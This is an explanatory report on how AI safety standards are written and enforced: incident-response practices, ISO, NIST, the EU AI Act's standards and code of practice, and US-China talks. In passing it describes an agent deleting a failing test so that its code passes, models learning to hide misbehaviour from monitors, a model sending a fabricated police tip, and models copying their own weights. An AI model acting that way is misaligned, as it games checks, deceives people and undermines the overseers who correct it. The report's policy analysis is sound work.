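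"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If an agent sends out private files because hidden text on a web page told it to, that is not a control incident. The exclusion distinguishes tricked agents from those that depart from their instructions, since the two need different remedies. The security company executive who wrote the TechRadar article considers the exclusion a blind spot, because the owner of the files suffers either way.

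Assessors could disagree about other parts of the definition. If an operator tells an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the one test that the program fails, one assessor might call this a significant breach of an implicit rule and another might call it bad programming. Under the practices, operators should define in advance what each agent may do, which partly solves the problem by making implicit limits explicit.

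The agencies group the practices into five phases:

| Phase | Practices | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Limit each agent's access, train staff with drills, and start only when senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Watch for actions outside the agent's task, and test the monitoring itself |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve evidence, shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones |
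| Recover | 7 | Check that the controls work before restarting |
| Report | 8 to 10 | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Some of these steps could go into a standard now. For example, before restarting, an operator should confirm that the shutdown mechanism works and that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying what the agent did. An assessor can watch both checks, and a working shutdown mechanism clearly reduces harm. The condition that senior leaders accept the risk is easy to verify but much weaker, because leaders can accept any risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 has the same flaw.

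The practices also call for "training-safe recovery", which means correcting a model's misbehaviour without teaching the model to hide it. Shah and colleagues warn that developers risk teaching a model to hide misbehaviour when they train it using the output of its monitor. The goal is sensible, but an assessor could not certify success, because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or has become better at concealing it.

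The whole document is voluntary and, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The agencies say it is not legal guidance, but The National Law Review expects people to use it as a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. A court could do so for the reasons Judge Hand gave in *The T.J. Hooper*, especially if a cheap step in the document would have prevented the damage.

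Small gaps in wording can make a reporting practice hard to assess. Slides from a NIST workshop in May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguish the continuous exchange of safety information from a formal report to a public authority. The October practices include both. They say developers should meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. Developers should also give the public details "as early as feasible", where appropriate, but two assessors could easily disagree about when that was.

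A fixed deadline would be easier to check, and a bill in the Senate would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. But the drafter has to decide when the 72 hours begin. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days. If the limit ran from discovery, only better monitoring would have shortened the time the tip went undetected.

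Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, assumes that incidents are inevitable. It therefore proposes to evaluate AI systems partly by whether staff can see what a system is doing and contain it when it goes wrong. If they can do neither, they may have to switch off far more than the faulty part.

NIST also plans to revise its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop also wanted consistent terms and a common format for reports. Investigators need both because an AI system can respond differently to the same situation twice. If they cannot reproduce an incident, the records made at the time may be the only evidence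 two assessors can agree on.

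## Which bodies write AI standards, and which should?

A standard for testing AI models must specify which tasks the model gets, what score counts as a pass and what happens after a failure. Each choice costs somebody money, so it matters who makes them. A committee of countries, several government agencies, an engineers' association and a group of leading developers all write AI standards, or documents that people use like standards.

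### From proposal to publication at ISO

ISO and the IEC write AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 1/SC 42, which they set up in 2017. Its members are countries, each represented by a national standards body such as ANSI in the United States or BSI in Britain. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 participating members and 25 observers. A company cannot join, but its employees can sit in a national delegation. Some outside groups, such as the benchmark consortium MLCommons, have formal links to the committee but no vote.

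A new standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A member proposes it, and the countries vote for 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. Those experts write a draft in a working group, where they speak for themselves and not for their countries.
3. The countries comment, and the experts revise the draft until no important group still strongly objects to anything substantial.
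4. All ISO and IEC member countries may vote on the revised draft, again for 12 weeks.
5. If the text changed in substance after that vote, the countries hold a final vote of 8 weeks.
6. ISO and the IEC publish the standard and review it at least every five years.

To pass either of the later votes, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count. If 40 countries vote, 11 can therefore stop a draft and send it back for more work.

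Roberts and Ziosi report that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. The three votes take about seven of those months, and most of the rest is spent drafting and answering comments. An outside organisation can sometimes submit a finished document for approval, which is quicker. Roberts and Ziosi warn, however, that the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get the wording they want.

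The committee also depends on its members to propose standards. Fort points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) that ISO and the IEC do not set their own agenda. If no member asks for a standard on, say, AI systems that copy themselves, nobody will start writing one.

### Who takes part

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for competing organisations. One said AI had the most diverse standards process they had seen. But charities, small companies and poorer countries were badly underrepresented, mainly because taking part takes so much time and money. Another interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures, by which time the quickest projects have finished.

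Some large technology companies pay people to work on standards full time. According to several interviewees, these companies place experts on the national committees of more than one country, which gives them influence over several votes. Poorer countries often abstain, and since abstentions don't count, the active delegations decide the result.

OpenAI and some other frontier developers are largely absent from SC 42. Internet companies had to agree on standards or their networks would not have connected. An AI model works without a safety standard, so its developer has less reason to spend two years in committee meetings. SC 42 may therefore lack the people who know most about the newest models.

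Wider participation can also slow the work down. Interviewees complained that people who attended irregularly reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled.

### NIST and its AI centre

NIST can publish guidance without countries having to vote on it, and its AI centre tests models itself. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name The Vanguard USA uses in its report on the voluntary October practices.

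In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with developers to test their models. The testing gives its staff direct experience that most ISO committee members lack. But the developers take part voluntarily, and no statute establishes the centre or lets it demand a model. A developer could withdraw its cooperation after an embarrassing result, and a president could close the centre without asking Congress.

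NIST also runs a consortium of about 280 organisations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes six task groups, one of which will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST develops with outside comments and then offers to private standards bodies. Starting from such a draft could save a committee such as SC 42 months of work, though the votes would take as long as before. The consortium is not very open. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements.

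*'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* explains that the executive order behind the latest name, dated 29 September 2026, keeps the government's existing definition of AI, so "super intelligence" covers the same systems. The order also gives officials 60 days to develop a possible new definition, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. ISO and the IEC published their definitions in 2022. If the American definition differs from theirs, a company might have to work out whether a product falls under both.

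### The other standard-setters

IEEE, an engineers' association, lets individuals and companies join its projects directly. It has published a standard on bias in algorithms and is working on criteria for evaluating language models. Fort does not consider it truly international, because a disproportionate share of its participants are American. She is more critical of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that some large US companies left over complaints about weak procedures and politically motivated proposals.

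Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It publishes reports on practices such as capability testing. Its members know the subject as well as anyone, and they don't need to persuade 40 countries. But they would be writing rules for themselves, as the chemical companies did in Responsible Care.

Britain, Japan, Singapore and Canada have government institutes for AI safety or security. Like the American centre, they can test models and publish methods without waiting for a formal standard.

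China's TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee under the country's internet regulator, published security requirements for generative AI services in 2024. Regulators use them when deciding whether a service may launch. Reviewers must check at least 1,000 of the model's answers and find at least 90 per cent acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. These requirements are easy to check, but they mostly cover what a model may say, including about politics. A model could meet them and still be able to hack into a power station. In 2025 the committee also helped produce a voluntary framework that covers weapons and loss of human control.

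| Body | Who belongs | Who decides | Usual speed | Openness | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | Countries, with one vote each | 18 to 36 months | Entry through national committees; most standards cost money | Voluntary, but trade rules favour its use |
| NIST and its AI centre | Government staff, advised by a consortium | The agency | Months | Guidance is free; little is public about the consortium | Voluntary unless a law or contract cites it |
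| IEEE | Individuals and companies | 75 per cent of the votes cast | Two to four years | Anyone can join a project; most standards cost money | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading developers | Its members | Months | Reports are free; outsiders have no vote | None |
| AI security institutes | Government staff | Each government | Weeks to months | Some results stay secret | Usually none |
| TC260 | Chinese agencies, companies and universities | The committee, under state direction | Months to two years | Drafts are open to public comment | Regulators rely on it |

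### A dedicated body

O'Keefe and colleagues want somebody to design a standards body for transformative AI in case the existing ones prove inadequate. Besides the speed and free access that the first section described, they want it to state how much each standard would reduce the worst risks if properly applied, which few standards bodies do. A developer that met a standard for protecting model weights would then know, for example, that its weights were protected against criminal gangs but not against intelligence agencies. They also want layers of standards, so that a company that has met every technical requirement must still look for dangers the standards don't list.

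The new body would seek accreditation from ANSI, which would make it more credible to lawmakers but would also require it to balance interests as described in the first section. If it gave its standards away, it would depend on donations or membership fees for money, and the developers have the most to give.

Cihon suggests the Joint Development Foundation as a possible place to develop AI safety standards. It gives groups a ready-made legal structure for writing a specification quickly, and ISO and the IEC accept its finished documents for a vote. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became an international standard this way in 2021. An AI safety group could draft quickly and seek international approval afterwards, which would address much of the concern about speed.

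It's less clear that developers would join a new body. Roberts and Ziosi consider the internet, where the newer Internet Engineering Task Force displaced ISO. They doubt this would work for AI safety, because AI developers, unlike internet companies, need outside pressure to adopt common standards. A new body would have no established ties to the governments and certifiers that can apply that pressure.

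### A division of labour

Roberts and Ziosi would have the established bodies keep responsibility for settled, higher-level matters, such as how a company manages risk, and have nimbler organisations, including the safety institutes and industry consortia, write the detailed specifications.

For the capability test in the previous section, an ISO standard could require an independent assessor to test each new model and the developer to keep the records. A safety institute would be responsible for the 300 hacking tasks and could replace them every month as models improved. The ISO committee would have to revise the standard only if the general duties changed.

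This arrangement uses each organisation for what it does best, but most of the safety would depend on the specification. If the institute chose easy tasks, every developer would pass, and the ISO certificate would make the result look more impressive than it was. A law that cited the standard would also give legal force to tasks that neither legislators nor the ISO committee had seen. The institute would need protection against pressure, such as a fixed budget and a requirement that institutes in other countries check its tests.

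The evidence for this proposal comes mainly from work on fairness in language models, where countries disagree about the goal as well as the method. An American rule of thumb treats hiring as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80 per cent of another's. One interviewee said it would be illegal to deploy a standard based on this rule in Britain. Agreement on catastrophic risks may come more easily than these interviews suggest, because nearly every government wants to keep chatbots from helping terrorists make a virus. But the slow procedures and the shortage of people who understand the newest models would remain.

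### A larger role for the safety institutes

Fort would give the safety institutes a central role in international standards, because they have technical staff, contacts abroad and the authority of a government. She compares three groups of countries and rates each for responsiveness (how quickly it could act), legitimacy and expertise:

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
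|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU and ten mostly allied countries that signed the Seoul Declaration of 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| All the countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The groups could work in parallel, with the institutes keeping their standards consistent. Most of the ratings are plausible, but the last example is odd. Fort assigns interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, to the group with the least expertise, even though she notes that NIST thinks it needs more basic science.

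She also doesn't rate independence separately. She counts the risk of industry capture under legitimacy, but governments can also put pressure on their own safety institutes. The NSA promoted a weak encryption method through NIST, and the American AI centre has had three names in three years. An institute that needs a developer's permission to test its models also has a reason to soften its findings.

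The institutes are still the strongest candidates to write test methods in terms of speed and expertise, since they run the tests. The established bodies have more legitimacy. A law giving the institutes a right of access to models would do more for their independence than any change in committee membership. A dedicated new body makes most sense as a fallback if governments close their institutes or ignore catastrophic risks.

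### What aviation did about rivals

No government can be sure of avoiding a catastrophe by regulating only its own developers. Civil aviation is a useful precedent because countries that distrust each other have followed common safety standards for decades.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began with a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944 and now has 193 member states. Its governing council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A country can opt out of a standard, but it must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. Other countries need not accept its aircraft and pilot certificates if its requirements for issuing them fall below ICAO's minimum.

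Since 1999 ICAO has audited how well each government oversees its airlines. The United States runs similar checks on foreign regulators. In May 2021 the FAA found that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any until September 2023, when Mexico regained its rating.

The Soviet Union joined ICAO in 1970, two years after its airline began flying to New York. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Both superpowers stayed in the organisation, and the next year its members unanimously agreed to amend the treaty to forbid using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

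*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar organisation for AI. The organisation would certify governments and leave each government to regulate its own companies. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries specialised chips.

The threat of exclusion would probably work on a country that needs foreign chips and customers. It would be weaker against the United States or China, which have large markets of their own. The United States already restricts chip sales to China to stay ahead, so it would have to offer to relax those limits to use chips as a reward for safety. Models would also be harder to inspect than airliners, which have to land at foreign airports, because a developer can train a model in a guarded building and never sell it.

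Rivals may therefore need a way to check each other's conduct before they can rely on a common standard. In the first section's invented example, each firm gains 1 if both adopt a precaution but loses 1 if it adopts alone. If each firm could see whether the other had adopted the precaution, each could promise to adopt it only as long as the other did.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines what research geopolitical rivals could share without helping each other do harm. It cautions that cooperation could advance dangerous abilities, expose secrets or give one side a chance to sabotage the other, but concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. Two governments could safely agree that an outside team must test a model before release,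 but a list of the steps in making a biological weapon, written to see whether a model knows them, would help anyone trying to build one.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration's trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry kept the words "artificial intelligence" but said it respected the American wording.

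An incident channel needs something like a standard, because the US and Chinese governments have to agree on what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese university's server during a test and damaged nothing, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's trigger, but might not if the channel covered only serious harm.

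Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own developers to report serious incidents, and would need technical staff to handle the reports. Negotiators could start from the definition of an incident in the October practices, but American developers report to the government voluntarily, so Washington may not receive the warnings it would need to pass on.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed going further by discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Agreed minimum requirements would be closer to ICAO's standards than an exchange of practices that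 each country could ignore, though neither government has offered audits like those that accompany ICAO's standards.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, it is unclear whether an officer who has two seconds to approve a computer's choice of target counts as involved. Trump also said at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

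The talks remain tied to the wider trade conflict. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who also handle the trade negotiations, led the first one. Their seniority could help turn a technical proposal into policy, but a dispute over chips or tariffs could also halt safety work. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

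## What happened when the EU built its AI law on standards?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it states most duties in general terms and relies on standards for the detail. The standards were so late that the EU postponed the duties they were meant to explain. The first standard to gain legal force describes how a company should organise its work but does not set a level of safety for its products.

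### From a general duty to a standard

The Act's most detailed duties fall on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI used as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, also counts. The label refers to harm to people's health, safety or rights in these settings. A chatbot that could help a terrorist make a virus is not high-risk in this sense, and the Act deals with such models separately.

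Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Article 15 requires its accuracy to be "appropriate", and Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively. Neither article gives a number or a test. A standard is supposed to supply the missing detail in five steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies.
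2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, which dates from June 2021, writes a draft. Experts join it through their national bodies.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, which CEN and CENELEC call an enquiry, and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act.
5. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Under Article 40, anyone who follows the standard then enjoys a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers.

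For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the company can check its own system and declare that it complies. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do this only if they have applied harmonised standards. Otherwise an outside body must examine the system.

The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It does not write the standards, but it monitors the work. It told the EU's ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as non-voting observers. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They used a checklist to assess whether each text was clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests were reproducible, which is close to assessing whether two assessors would agree. They found problems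 with the amount of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together.

JTC 21 had to write a new standard for Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Adopting the obvious existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, would have been quicker, but the Commission rejected it because its idea of risk and its overall aim differed too much from the Act's. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 chooses which risks it will accept, while the Act exists to protect the public from the company's product.

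### Three years to the first standard

The Commission made its request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so JTC 21 began drafting standards while politicians were still negotiating the text. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 30 April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act.

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. They assigned a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to be published without the usual second vote on the final text if the national bodies approved it at the enquiry stage. Some members objected. Skipping the second vote saves months, but a country that approved a draft at the enquiry stage cannot reject changes made afterwards.

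The quality management standard, EN 18286, went to enquiry on 30 October 2025. It seems to have had a second vote anyway, because iTeh Standards' sales page for it, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records one that closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

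By then the EU had changed the law's timetable. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and companies might have had to obey them without a single finished standard. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the starting date depend on when standards and other help became available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained. (ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, helps run JTC 21's work on inclusiveness.) That would have given companies in JTC 21 a reason to work slowly, although the proposal set final dates to limit the delay.

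Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Duties for the listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the late preparation of standards as a reason for the delays. The Legal 500 article warns companies not to count on another extension.

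The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterward. If the company in the example starts selling its ranking software in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the software may never have to meet the high-risk duties.

The other standards may still arrive close to the deadline. EN 18286 took about eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to reach the Official Journal. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in May 2026. At the same pace, it would gain legal effect around the end of April 2027, leaving companies seven months to adopt it. The cybersecurity standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), was still a draft in mid-2026.

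If a standard is late, the duties will apply without it, and each company will have to find its own way to show that it complies. The Commission can write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so and preferred to consider issuing guidance, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

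### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is a management-system standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, suitable for any industry. The standard follows Article 17, which requires written procedures for designing and testing the system, managing its data, monitoring it after sale, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. The provider must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each of these.

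This means the company selling the ranking software must have a procedure for testing accuracy before release, follow it and keep the results. If customers report that the software rejects good applicants, the company must investigate and, if necessary, correct the software. An auditor could check whether the company has done these things.

The presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, so CEN and CENELEC's claim that the standard "changes everything" is hard to accept. A company must still show that its software meets Articles 9 to 15, which cover the system's own risks, data, accuracy and oversight. EN 18286 touches on several of these subjects, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But a procedure for managing data does not show that the data are good enough. Until the other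 standards are ready, a company can have a legally recognised quality management system without an agreed way to measure the quality of its product.

The Commission hints at this weakness in its own checklist, where it says requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 can hardly avoid regulating the company, because Article 17 does so too. Still, the product standards would do the most for safety, and they are taking longer.

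Even the complete set of standards would do little about the catastrophes that concern longtermists. The exception might be AI in critical infrastructure, where better testing and oversight could stop a failure in a power grid or water supply from spreading.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thinks large technology companies have too much influence over JTC 21. In January 2025 it reported that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025.

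In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman points out that the standards involve choices that are not purely technical. Suppose the ranking software wrongly rejects 8 per cent of suitable applicants under 50 and 16 per cent of those over 50. A standard could forbid such a gap, limit it, or only require the company to measure and explain it. Engineers can measure the gap, but their training does not equip them to decide how much unfairness society should accept.

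The Commission answered that writing these standards takes industry's technical knowledge, and that companies will be the main users. It also cited a survey of JTC 21 that began in March 2025, in which more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia. Some of these groups have real influence. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group for the risk and quality management standards, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group.

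The survey and the campaigners' count could both be accurate, since they were done at different times and a self-employed consultant might be counted as "independent" in one and as corporate in the other. Outsiders can't settle the question because JTC 21 does not publish its members' employers. The Commission says it doesn't know them either, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so it might not notice if six experts from six countries all worked for the same company.

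Secrecy is therefore the best-supported part of the complaint. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents private, so ETUC's newsletter about JTC 21 has to refer readers to their national standards bodies for details of unfinished projects. Experts also agree not to reveal who said what, or whom a colleague works for, without permission.

There are legal arguments on both sides. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing minutes and drafts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that anyone can comment during the enquiry. Parliament and member states can also object formally after a standard is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw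 the citation.

These safeguards let people challenge the text but not see how it came about. Readers of the draft could see that it set no limit on the gap between age groups, but not that an employee of a hiring-software company had asked the committee to remove one. In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho praised the Commission's cooperation but pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants.

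Privacy has benefits. Nuclear operators, for example, admit mistakes to their industry body partly because it keeps its reports confidential. But members of JTC 21 are writing rules for other people as well as themselves, so the public has a stronger claim to know who they are. CEN and CENELEC could publish each expert's employer and summarize the main disagreements without attributing remarks to anyone. This would take little effort and would let outsiders test the claim that companies dominate the committee.

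On 27 November 2026 Anjinho sided with the campaigners on this point and asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). EN 18286 had already been in legal force for six weeks, but a change could still affect the remaining standards.

The objection to leaving value judgements to engineers is harder to resolve. If JTC 21 declines to set a limit on unfairness, each company will choose its own, which is worse for anyone worried about corporate influence. Parliament could have set limits in the Act but mostly used the word "appropriate" instead. If the Commission wrote common specifications, the choice would at least be made by officials whom Parliament can question, but they would need the same technical advice and would probably get much of it from the same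 companies.

### A separate route for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that frontier developers routinely pass. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

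No harmonised standard exists for these duties, and the Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC covered only high-risk systems. Until one exists, the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. A provider that uses another method must show the Commission that the method is adequate.

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code in a little over nine months, with comments from about a thousand participants. It came out on 10 July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider whose model qualifies.

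The safety chapter is about catastrophic risk in a way that EN 18286 is not. Every signatory with a qualifying model must consider four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- humans losing control of the model
- manipulation of people on a large scale.

The developer has to write a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers, usually according to what the model can do, and specifies the safeguards each tier requires. The tiers must be measurable and include a margin for error. The developer then tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The developer must normally let qualified outsiders test the model too, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe. Before release, the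 developer must report the results to the Commission's AI Office.

The code also calls for lighter tests at chosen points during development, as well as before release. Developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach within five days and a death within ten. Security breaches include a model copying its own weights to another computer. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

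Another commitment concerns responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles a developer has to assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For the risk of biological weapons, for example, a board committee might oversee the work, a senior manager own the risk, a risk officer monitor that manager, and an auditor check whether the arrangement works. The roles are meant to keep everyone from assuming that somebody else is watching. The Commission published a legal analysis with a checklist more than a year after the code, which suggests that developers could not easily tell what they had to do from the code alone.

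| | EN 18286 | The code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is for | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Who wrote it | Experts from national standards bodies | Experts appointed by the Commission |
| Time to write | Just over three years | Just over nine months |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption |
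| When the duties start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The code was finished faster than the standards partly because its drafters, although they listened to everyone, did not need national bodies to approve the text. Their task was also easier in one respect because they left the hardest decision, how much risk is too much, to the developers. The code names the dangers, but each developer writes its own risk tiers and its own test of what is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same flaw, but under the code a regulator reads what the developer writes. The AI Office can question a lenient threshold, and the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

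Companies had influence here too. Model providers attended separate workshops with the drafters, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. But the process was more open than JTC 21's, because the public could read successive drafts and knew who had written them.

The code may not last, because developers could instead gain the presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, if CEN and CENELEC write one. A standard with clear limits on risk would be a large improvement on the code, but one that resembled EN 18286 would make it harder for the AI Office to challenge the developer of a dangerous model if its paperwork was in order.

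## Have AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks led to binding rules?

Europe passed its AI law first and left the details to standards. In the United States, AI companies began writing their own safety rules in 2023. California and New York later passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish such rules and follow them. Neither law limits how much risk a company may take, so each company still decides how dangerous a model it may release.

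### Karnofsky's model

Holden Karnofsky described a path of this kind in 2023. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks, and had helped METR develop the idea that AI companies should tie their safeguards to their models' abilities. (He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.) His model has four steps:

1. Somebody publishes an AI safety standard that is both protective and practical. A protective standard greatly reduces an important risk. A practical one costs a company no more business than it has to.
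2. Companies promise to follow it. They may agree with it, want good publicity or a better defence in court, or hope that rivals will follow. If they expect regulation anyway, they may want it to build on a standard they can live with.
3. Backing out becomes costly, because a company that breaks its promise looks bad.
4. People tighten the standard and enforce it more strictly, and governments eventually turn it into law.

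To learn how standards had worked in other industries, Karnofsky offered researchers at least $75 an hour to write case studies. He did one himself, on farm animal welfare, by interviewing Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on the subject. Some welfare standards describe what most farms already do, and nearly every farm adopts them. Animal welfare groups run stricter ones, which fewer farms adopt.

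A standard tends to stay about as strict as it started because the people who revise it don't want to lose members. Suppose 100 farms follow a standard, and 40 would leave if it doubled the required space per hen. The revisers will probably ask for only a little more space. Karnofsky concluded that the first draft of a standard may matter far more than later ones, although somebody can always start a competing standard.

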